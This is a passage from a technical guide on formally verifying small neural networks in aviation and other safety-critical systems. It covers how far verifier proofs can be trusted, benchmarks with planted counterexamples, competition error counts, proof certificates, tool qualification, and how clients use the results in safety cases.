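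The tool was tested on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, 4- to 8-bit parameters, and up to four flipped bits. Its bounding step was up to 30 times faster than checking each flip separately. For most of the networks, the tool proved that no modelled flip could break robustness within the chosen input region.

By default, the guarantee covers a fault in one stored weight or bias at a time. Faults in the program code or in the values passed between layers need other protection. Error-correcting memory repairs most single bit flips, and a checksum that the device recalculates regularly can detect changed weights. Both are simpler than a proof for every region of inputs, so the proof is most useful for a device without error-correcting memory, or for one in which a single wrong output could do harm before the next checksum.

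## How far the verification tool can be trusted

"Proved" means that a program reported a proof, and the program can be wrong even if its method is sound. A false proof can come from a coding error, rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic, a misread model file that leads the tool to analyse a different network, or a wrongly encoded property.

In a public example from 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in VNN-COMP's image transformer benchmark, and no other tool could produce a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the claim later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver. ACT's 200 unexplained proofs in 2026 were on the same benchmark.

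### Networks with planted counterexamples

Most verifiers search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. To catch a false proof, a tester therefore needs a property that is known to be false but whose counterexample the search will miss. Zhou and colleagues trained networks with such hidden counterexamples. They picked a point near the edge of an input's permitted neighbourhood and trained the network to give a wrong answer there, by a small margin, and a correct answer at every other point that an attack could find. They kept a planted counterexample only if it was not found by 1,000 restarts of projected gradient descent, with 5,000 steps each, or by a second set of attacks.

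Zhou and colleagues produced 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs. In the two networks where they measured this, changing a counterexample by less than 0.001 was enough on average to correct the network's answer, although the inputs could vary by 0.2 or 0.5.

| Tool | False properties tested | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
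| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 206 | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each small block of values with its average. The library assumed that the blocks never overlap and never leave gaps. When a network broke this assumption, the library gave no warning and bounded the wrong function. Its developers have fixed the fault, and both verifiers have adopted the fix.

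Nobody has established what caused Marabou's 29 false proofs, though its developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver. The 2024 version produced no false proofs, but it no longer accepts transformers, which had accounted for 19 of the earlier ones.

A clean record on this benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tool that proves few properties has few chances to be wrong. On one group of networks, PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary properties and α,β-CROWN proved up to 45%. Some of α,β-CROWN's developers helped create the benchmark and published their own tool's fault, which is to their credit.

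*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) tests whether verifiers report false violations, using networks built so that their robustness can be proved by hand. One construction uses pairs of neurons that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+c)$ with $b>c$. The first is never smaller than the second, but a verifier that bounds them separately may not account for this. The tests exposed an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

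### Wrong answers in the competitions

The VNN-COMP organisers count the answers they judge wrong in the main track. In 2025 they counted twice, first checking counterexamples strictly and then allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

| Tool | 2025, strict | 2025, with tolerance | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
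| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

These totals include invalid or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate how many of the answers judged wrong were false proofs. Agate had by far the most wrong answers in 2026, with 955, partly because of the counterexample bug mentioned earlier, which its developer has since fixed. NeuralSAT gave 86 of its 94 wrong answers, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on a single benchmark of sentence classifiers, which suggests one systematic fault in each tool. The verifier written largely by an AI assistant, vibecheck, gave no wrong answers.

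The totals can also omit false proofs. Troxell and colleagues point out that the organisers assume a claimed proof is correct when no tool produces a valid counterexample.

The tolerance changes the property being checked. The small network $y=h_1+h_2$ from earlier never exceeds 2 and reaches exactly 2 at the input (1, 0), so a proof of $y\le 2$ is correct. But with a tolerance of one millionth, any output above 1.999999 counts as a violation, so (1, 0) counts as a counterexample and the proof counts as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues introduced the tolerance after finding that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another.

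Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026 so that a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise another tool's proof. In a cruise control benchmark with 50 properties, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and vibecheck each reported 17 counterexamples. All three received full points for these answers, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated. A client who gets such a result should treat the property as having no margin.

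### Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic

Rounding can make a verifier accept a false bound. Suppose a verifier works with three significant digits and the true maximum of an output is 2.504. Rounding to the nearest value gives 2.50, which appears to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. Real verifiers keep 7 or 16 digits, but rounding errors can accumulate over millions of operations, and branch and bound often stops as soon as a bound barely meets the requirement, so even a small error can matter.

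*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* showed in 2020 that such errors can make a verifier's results wrong. It described an efficient search for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims about a trained network. It also presented networks designed to make an incomplete verifier produce wrong results. A year later, Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors inside a mixed-integer solver. Szász and colleagues, who describe that work, consider sound verifiers based on bound propagation free of this particular weakness.

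The standard remedy is *outward rounding*, the pessimistic rounding mentioned earlier for PyRAT. In the example, the verifier would round the upper bound up to 2.51 and correctly withhold the proof. This makes the bounds slightly wider and the calculation slower. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for ordinary processors, although they use graphics cards for large networks. For a component the size of ACAS Xu, an ordinary processor is usually fast enough.

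Exact fractions avoid rounding, but their numerators and denominators keep growing, which makes a full verification run very slow. A faster precaution is to prove a slightly stricter limit, such as 2.49 instead of 2.5. This protects against small rounding errors but not against coding errors. Neither approach covers rounding on the device, which needs the separate margin described earlier.

### Replaying inputs and running a second tool

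Replaying every counterexample on the device, as recommended earlier, takes almost no time and exposes false alarms. A similar check can reveal some false proofs. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and compares the network's internal values with the bounds ACT has computed. A single value outside its bounds shows that the verifier is wrong. This check would probably have caught the pooling fault, since the library was bounding a different calculation from the one the network performed. However, because it only tests samples, it can miss an error that affects few inputs.

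A second verifier offers more protection, provided it shares little code with the first. NeuralSAT would have confirmed ten of α,β-CROWN's false proofs if both tools had used neuron splitting. SuperSimple, like α,β-CROWN, uses the auto_LiRPA library, and several tools call the Gurobi solver. PyRAT is a better second verifier to use with α,β-CROWN because it has its own zonotope code.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 proofs and PyRAT 1,586, so PyRAT could confirm at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. On small components, requiring both tools to agree loses very few proofs. Each tool proved 139 properties for ACAS Xu and 45 for the Collins life estimators.

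Two tools that read the same wrong property file will give the same wrong answer. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB comes with ready-made parsers for property files, which should reduce the misreadings that the loose syntax of version 1.0 allowed. But a fault in a shared parser would affect every tool that uses it.

### Certificates for proofs

A verifier can also produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how to do this using Marabou for proofs that split into cases.

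The certificate is a tree that copies the verifier's search. Each split on a ReLU creates two branches, and each branch ends in a set of linear equations and bounds that no input can satisfy. The checker has to confirm this without solving the problem again. It relies on the Farkas lemma, a classical result about linear constraints, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) states for constraints of the form

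$$AV=0,\qquad l\le V\le u,$$

where $V$ lists all the values in the network and $A$ holds the coefficients of the equations. If no $V$ satisfies these constraints, there is a list of multipliers $w$ for which $w^{\mathsf T}AV$ is negative for every $V$ within the bounds. But $AV=0$ would make it zero, which is a contradiction. Finding $w$ takes work, while checking it takes only multiplication and addition.

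For the small network, suppose the verifier looks for an input with $y\ge 2.5$. Three equations are available:

- $h_1+h_2-y=0$, which always holds
- $x_1+x_2-h_1=0$, if the first ReLU is active
- $x_1-x_2-h_2=0$, if the second ReLU is active

In this example every multiplier is 1 or 0, so the checker simply adds the equations listed for each case.

| Case | Equations added | Sum | Highest value of the left side |
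|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU inactive | First | $h_1+h_2-y=0$ | $0+2-2.5=-0.5$ |
| Both active | All three | $2x_1-y=0$ | $2-2.5=-0.5$ |
| Only the first active | First two | $x_1+x_2+h_2-y=0$ | $1+1+0-2.5=-0.5$ |

The left side would have to be zero but is at most −0.5, so all three cases are impossible and the output stays below 2.5. The top row also uses the bound $h_2 \le 2$, which follows from $x_1-x_2\le 2$. The certificate records such a derived bound as a *lemma*, with the reason for it.

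The checker first confirms that the top of the tree matches the original problem. It then visits every branch, checks that each lemma follows from a permitted rule, and does the sum at the end of the branch. If a sum fails because of rounding in the verifier, another proof-producing solver can supply a replacement proof for that branch.

The main drawback of producing proofs is the memory they require. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reports that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks, because the number of splits can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and so roughly 300 equations. If each case stores one 8-byte multiplier per equation, a proof with a million cases would need about 2.4 GB before counting any lemmas. The overhead depends much more on how often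 the verifier splits than on the size of the network.

The checker is also a program and can contain errors. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) addresses this with a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. It includes a machine-checked proof of the version of the Farkas lemma that the checker needs. A checker that only reruns similar software would be less convincing. Manino and colleagues decided not to rely on the usual validation of proofs from C verifiers because it uses other C verifiers, which could be wrong in the same way.

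A certificate protects against errors in the verifier's search and arithmetic, but not against a misread model file if the verifier's own code translates that file into equations for the checker. Few tools offer certificates so far, and VNN-COMP does not require them, although its organisers call this a long-term goal.

### Tool qualification

In aviation, a manufacturer has to *qualify* a tool if it replaces or automates a required check and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, the tool qualification standard, sets five levels of rigour. The level required depends on what the tool could do wrong and on the design assurance level (DAL) of the software.

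A verifier can't insert an error into the product, but it can fail to detect one. If the manufacturer uses it only for the check it automates, the lowest tool qualification level, TQL-5, is enough at any DAL. If the manufacturer also relies on the proof to drop a different check or leave out a safeguard, the tool needs TQL-4, the next level up, for software at DAL A or B.

For TQL-5, the manufacturer describes what it needs the tool to do, in which environment and with what limitations, and then tests the installed version against that description. It doesn't need evidence of how the tool was developed. For TQL-4, it needs some of that evidence, including requirements for the tool itself and tests against them, which a university team may never have written. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires a justification that the analysis method is sound.

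No set of examples covers every possible model and property, so testing a verifier leaves the same gap as testing a neural network. Problems with known answers, such as the planted counterexamples, are still the obvious choice for a qualification test. The manufacturer should add cases that use the same layers and settings as its own component, since the pooling fault affected only networks with one kind of layer.

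Research tools are difficult to qualify because the evidence applies only to one version used in one way. α,β-CROWN's team maintains a main version and a separate competition version, and both depend on PyTorch, a large machine learning library, and on graphics card software. An update to any of these can change the results, so the manufacturer would have to assess each update and perhaps repeat the tests. The manufacturer could keep using an old version but would then miss fixes such as the one to auto_LiRPA.

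If the verifier issues a certificate with every proof and a qualified checker confirms each one, the manufacturer no longer relies on the verifier's unchecked output and can replace or update the verifier freely. The manufacturer then has to qualify only the checker, which is small and rarely changes, and the step that turns the model file into equations.

Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of the 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026, and none of these descriptions mentions qualification. A commercial supplier may still have qualified a verifier for a particular customer. A manufacturer that plans to replace tests with proofs should ask for the qualification documents for the exact version of the verifier it will use.

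## What the client receives and how it is used

At the end of a project, the supplier gives the client a report and its supporting files. The client then has to act on each result, which may mean changing the component, and use the proofs in the wider argument that the product is safe.

### What a usable report contains

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, written at NASA by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), defines evidence as a development product together with a checkable statement about it. A proof fits this definition only if an engineer outside the project could rerun the query. The supplier therefore has to provide the model and property files, the verifier's exact version and settings, and a record of the hardware and time limit used for each query.

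The specimen below is for the imaginary bearing monitor, and all its numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model | Release 4.2, with the checksum of its ONNX file |
| Input set | 1,000 recorded windows; every reading may vary by 5% |
| Property | The estimate stays within 20 hours of the estimate for the recorded window |
| Arithmetic | Real numbers; the device differs from the model by at most 0.1 hours, so the verifier used a limit of 19.8 hours |
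| Tool | Verifier version 3.1, splitting neurons, one graphics card, 10 minutes per query |
| Proved | 820 |
| Refuted | 60 |
| Undecided | 120 |

The verifier's limit is 0.2 hours stricter than the requirement because the property compares two estimates, and each could be off by 0.1 hours on the device.

This result means that, for 820 of these 1,000 recordings, no 5% change in the readings can move release 4.2's estimate by more than 20 hours.

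It would overstate the results to say that the monitor tolerates 5% sensor error 93% of the time. The 93% is 820 divided by the 880 decided queries, which leaves out the 120 undecided ones. "Of the time" would be justified only if the recordings were a random sample of future flights. "Tolerates" implies that the estimates are right, but the property only limits how much they change.

The client also needs the result for each recording, every counterexample as a file, and an explanation of how the supplier chose the recordings. If the supplier dropped recordings on which the network was already wrong, the percentage will look better than it should.

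### Acting on each outcome

Setting a pass mark before the run helps the client decide whether to continue it. If the client had required proofs for 95% of the recordings, release 4.2 would already have failed, because the 60 refuted queries cap the share at 94%, and more computing could not change that. With a pass mark of 90%, the client would need proofs for 80 of the 120 undecided recordings, so continuing might be worthwhile.

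The client can use a proved query as evidence of stability around one recording, for one release and one size of disturbance. Its engineers should state those limits next to the claim in the safety case, since later readers may never open the verification report.

When the verifier refutes a query, the engineers first run the counterexample on the device. An input that moves the estimate by 19.9 hours breaks the verifier's stricter limit but meets the 20-hour requirement, so that recording is still undecided. If the device does violate the requirement, the engineers check whether the sensors could produce those readings, including when one is faulty. If the sensors could not, the engineers can narrow the input set, write down the reason and run the query again.

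If a counterexample could occur in operation, engineers look for its cause. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes counterexamples as valuable products of verification. Elbit's engineers trace each failure of the wildfire detector to particular background textures or fire configurations, then add matching data and retrain, according to Refaeli and colleagues. Their paper gives no results for a retrained network, so it is unclear how many of the failures this removes.

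Retraining a network on counterexamples can weaken the evidence used to qualify it. In their 2026 runway study for GE Aerospace, Paul and colleagues require independent datasets for development and qualification, because a network can otherwise be tuned to pass the qualification tests. Once engineers have trained on a failing recording, it becomes development data, and they need a new recording to replace it in the final run.

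An undecided query never counts as proved, however many attacks have failed to find a counterexample. The engineers can split its input set, try another solver or train a smaller network. Splitting is the least disruptive option, and it lets a verifier reuse earlier work, because a combination of ReLU signs that is impossible on the whole set is impossible on every part of it. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a version of Marabou that saves such findings and runs up to 1.9 times as fast on sequences of related queries. Training a smaller network is more drastic, because it discards the 820 proofs the client already has.

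When a query times out, Elbit's team changes the solver's settings or the limits on the inputs. Changing the limits can let the solver finish a proof, but only of a narrower statement, so the report should give both the original and the new limits.

### Changing the design when a proof fails

If retraining on new data doesn't help, the client can change the design. The options differ in what they cost.

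| Change | Cost in accuracy | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower operating limits | None inside the limits | The component is off outside them |
| Training for robustness | Sometimes large | None |
| Network monotone by construction | Depends on the task | None |
| Runtime monitor | None while the network is in use | False alarms switch the network off |
| Conventional fallback | Often lower while the fallback is in use | Little, because the function keeps running |

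*Narrower limits* are the simplest change. Suppose the bearing monitor's proofs hold only below a certain shaft speed, and the aircraft spends 4% of its flight time above that speed. The software then has to reject readings from that 4%. This may be a poor choice if bearings wear fastest at high speed, when the monitor would be off.

*Training for robustness* keeps the component available everywhere but can make it considerably less accurate, as happened with Kaulen's image classifiers. A component that reads a few sensors may lose much less accuracy. To find out, the client has to train one version for robustness and one without, then test both on the same data.

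A network can also be *monotone by construction*, so that nobody has to verify this property after training. One method starts with a network $g$ whose output changes by at most $\lambda$ when its input changes by 1, and adds a straight line:

$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda x.$$

When $x$ rises by 1, $g$ can fall by at most $\lambda$ and the line rises by $\lambda$, so $f$ never falls. It also never rises by more than $2\lambda$. With $\lambda=2$, the network can't follow a quantity that rises by 5 per unit of input, so accuracy can suffer. The proof assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding on the device can still cause tiny decreases in $f$.

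MathWorks' *Building Confidence in AI with Constrained Deep Learning* applies the idea to the remaining life of turbine engines, combining partially and fully monotone networks so that the estimate can only fall. On one test engine, the constrained network did better than an ordinary convolutional one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because remaining life falls by one cycle per cycle by definition, which favors a network that can produce only falling estimates, and a single engine doesn't show what drawbacks the constraint has in general. An estimate that can never rise also can't recover from one falsely low value, which could lead to premature replacement.

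A *runtime monitor* is a program that checks the component while it operates. The simplest kind tests whether each input lies inside the region covered by a proof. A monitor that wrongly rejects only one valid input in a thousand still raises 3.6 false alarms an hour if the component runs once a second.

For controllers, *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that does part of the proof during operation. The monitor repeatedly computes which states the system could reach in the near future and verifies the barrier function only there, instead of proving it valid everywhere in advance. If the check fails, the monitor can trigger a fail-safe before the system leaves the verified region.

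The guarantee holds only if every check finishes on time. If observations are $\varepsilon$ apart and the fail-safe needs a warning time of $h$, each check must cover the next $2\varepsilon+h$ and finish within $\varepsilon$. A vehicle that needs 2 seconds to stop and observes its state every 0.1 seconds must verify the next 2.2 seconds in less than 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues report little overhead in a satellite rendezvous case study, but a manufacturer would need a worst-case execution time for the monitor on its own processor. The monitor does not need access to the controller, so a client could use it with a network whose weights the supplier keeps secret.

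A *conventional fallback* gives the monitor something to switch to. In the Simplex architecture, which Henzinger and colleagues mention, a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions. The backup usually performs less well than the network, since otherwise the manufacturer would have had no reason to use a network, and it also takes up memory. An ACAS Xu that carried the full lookup table as a backup would lose the memory saving that justified the network, which is why safety nets store only the corrections.

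### Where the proof fits in a safety argument

A safety argument starts with a claim about the product, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. Engineers often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For the bearing monitor, the claim "sensor noise does not disturb the estimate" would need four supports:

- The verifier's proofs, for readings that vary by up to 5%.
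- The sensor maker's measurements, to show that the noise stays below 5%.
- An analysis of the recordings, to show that they represent real flights.
- A comparison of the device with the model.

If the noise reaches 8%, the proofs are still true but no longer support the claim. The client can discover this only by recording the noise in service, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for deployment evidence that shows when a verification's assumptions no longer hold.

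Proofs support only part of such an argument. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) describes a safety case for the object detector in an automated parking system, with separate arguments about the data, the design and training of the network, and the test results. Agogino and colleagues include formal methods in a list that also includes requirements, model performance, implementation and integration. They don't say how much evidence is enough for a given level of criticality.

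The parking study then computes confidence values for the safety case. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues instead that proofs, statistics, simulations and field records differ in kind and should not be merged into one score. The second view is more convincing for proofs. An overall confidence of 0.9 would not show whether the missing 0.1 comes from undecided queries, which more computing might settle, or from unrepresentative recordings, which more computing would not fix.

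### GE Aerospace's case for a runway system

The GE Aerospace study is a worked example of such an argument for the hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft along the runway. Three cameras on the nose and wings each feed a separate unit made up of an input filter and a network. The flight management system combines the three units' estimates and sends commands to the autopilot.

Paul and colleagues build the argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to approval for software that existing standards don't suit:

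- *Intent*: the written requirements correctly and completely capture the behaviour that the stakeholders want.
- *Correctness*: the implementation meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
- *Innocuity*: any part of the implementation that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable effect.

Each property depends on premises that need evidence. A proof fits best under Correctness, where engineers can use the requirements to connect a network's robustness and stability to hazards on the aircraft. But Paul and colleagues prescribe no tool or method for any premise, and they report no verifier run on the network. They use "formalisation" to mean writing hazards and requirements in SADL, a structured language close to English, so that a database can trace one to the other.

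The network takes 128 brightness values as input and has about 160 neurons, so its size did not prevent a proof. Its original creators kept it small by shrinking the camera images so that they could analyse it with Marabou.

The wording of the requirements is a bigger obstacle. To guard against robustness failures, Paul and colleagues require the training data to include all known non-adversarial variations that could affect the output. A reviewer can check the data against this requirement, but a verifier can't use it because it sets no limit on what the network computes. A verifier could work with a requirement that the estimated distance change by at most half a metre when no brightness value changes by more than 0.02 (both figures are invented).

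Innocuity is harder to show, since nobody can point to the parts of a network that no requirement calls for. Paul and colleagues list the ways the component could fail and require a remedy for each, either in the component or further downstream. A counterexample could add an entry to this list, but no verifier can show that the list is complete, which Paul and colleagues concede is hard to prove.

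Paul and colleagues list a wrong estimate from an ordinary image as one failure. Their remedy is for the flight management system to announce a failure when all three units disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would not catch the error if all three networks had learned the same mistake from similar data, because they would agree. They also consider a version with no human to take over, in which an announcement alone would not keep the aircraft on the runway. They describe the triple arrangement as a simple notional example, and a real design would need more.

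A proof of stability would not be enough on its own here. In the tests, the network's mean squared error was four to six times as high on night images as on morning, afternoon or overcast images, so it could be perfectly stable at night and still give the autopilot a wrong position.

In an earlier study from the same programme, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) built the same three arguments for a less critical component, a level D battery monitor in the backup power supply of a flight recorder. They treated the network as a black box and proposed a review or a test as sufficient evidence for every premise that applied. Their database can store results from formal tools, but the arguments do not require any.

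### What to prove again after an update

Agogino and colleagues treat a retrained network as a new model that replaces the old one. New proofs must likewise replace the old ones. Other changes affect only part of the evidence.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Every property, and the comparison of device and model |
| New code for preparing the inputs | Properties whose input sets depend on that code |
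| Recalibrated or replaced sensor | Properties whose limits came from the old sensor |
| New compiler or processor | The comparison of device and model |
| Wider operating conditions | Queries for the added conditions |
| Fault found in the verifier | Every proof the fault could have affected |

Retraining can unintentionally break a verified property. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a digit classifier that stayed robust around all 25 of its verified samples after retraining, helped by extra training data derived from the earlier proofs. It also describes an ACAS Xu network that lost the property concerning an intruder directly ahead. The researchers restored this property by adjusting parameters in the last layer until the values there met the limits recorded in the old proof. They could have continued the repair through earlier layers, but warn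 that this may reduce accuracy.

Comparing totals can hide lost proofs. If the next release of the bearing monitor has 870 proofs instead of 820, it may still have lost some of the original 820, so engineers should compare the releases recording by recording. They also have to regenerate the property files, because the property limits how far the output can move from the network's own estimate, and the new network gives new estimates. If a classifier is checked only on images it labels correctly, the set of checked images changes too. Counting proofs as a share of all test images keeps the releases comparable.

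### How clients use results today

The best-documented use is as a development aid. Elbit's engineers use counterexamples to choose training data, and Airbus has changed how it trains its stress networks to remove the instability that verification measured. Both uses are still in trials. Refaeli and colleagues think more work is needed before verification can become part of the standard development process, mainly because real industrial networks are often larger than the one they studied.

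Documented cases of clients using verification results as supporting evidence in an approval are much harder to find. The closest is EASA's study with Collins Aerospace of the life estimator, but it did not lead to a product approval. Collins's altitude adviser did go through an agreed approval route, but Collins relied on test results for it.

Certification credit means that a regulator accepts a result as meeting one of its requirements. None of the studies and company accounts cited so far documents such credit for a proof about a neural network, though an applicant might have received it and kept it confidential. Christensen and colleagues come closest to requesting it in detail. They argue that their safety nets meet two EASA objectives: IMP-11, to verify the network against its requirements once it is part of the component, and IMP-12, to confirm that this verification is complete.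 They base this on running every input on the grid and checking that exactly one network or stored table handles it. This is their own reading of the objectives, and they report no decision by EASA.

The limits on design assurance levels explain part of the gap, but regulators also lack experience with this kind of evidence. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report for the FAA, finds uncertainty about how to certify systems that use machine learning and recommends new standards and certification processes. Acceptance is slow even without neural networks. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that produces evidence about the code of runtime monitors. The tool's developers find few successful deployments of formal methods in safety-critical practice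 and are still working to make their own evidence acceptable to auditors.

A client that hopes for credit should therefore approach the regulator before paying for the full run. They need to agree on which objective the proofs would support, which tests (if any) they would replace, and how many undecided queries are acceptable. In the United States, an applicant can seek this agreement in an issue paper. Without an agreement, the client should budget for all the tests as well as the proofs.
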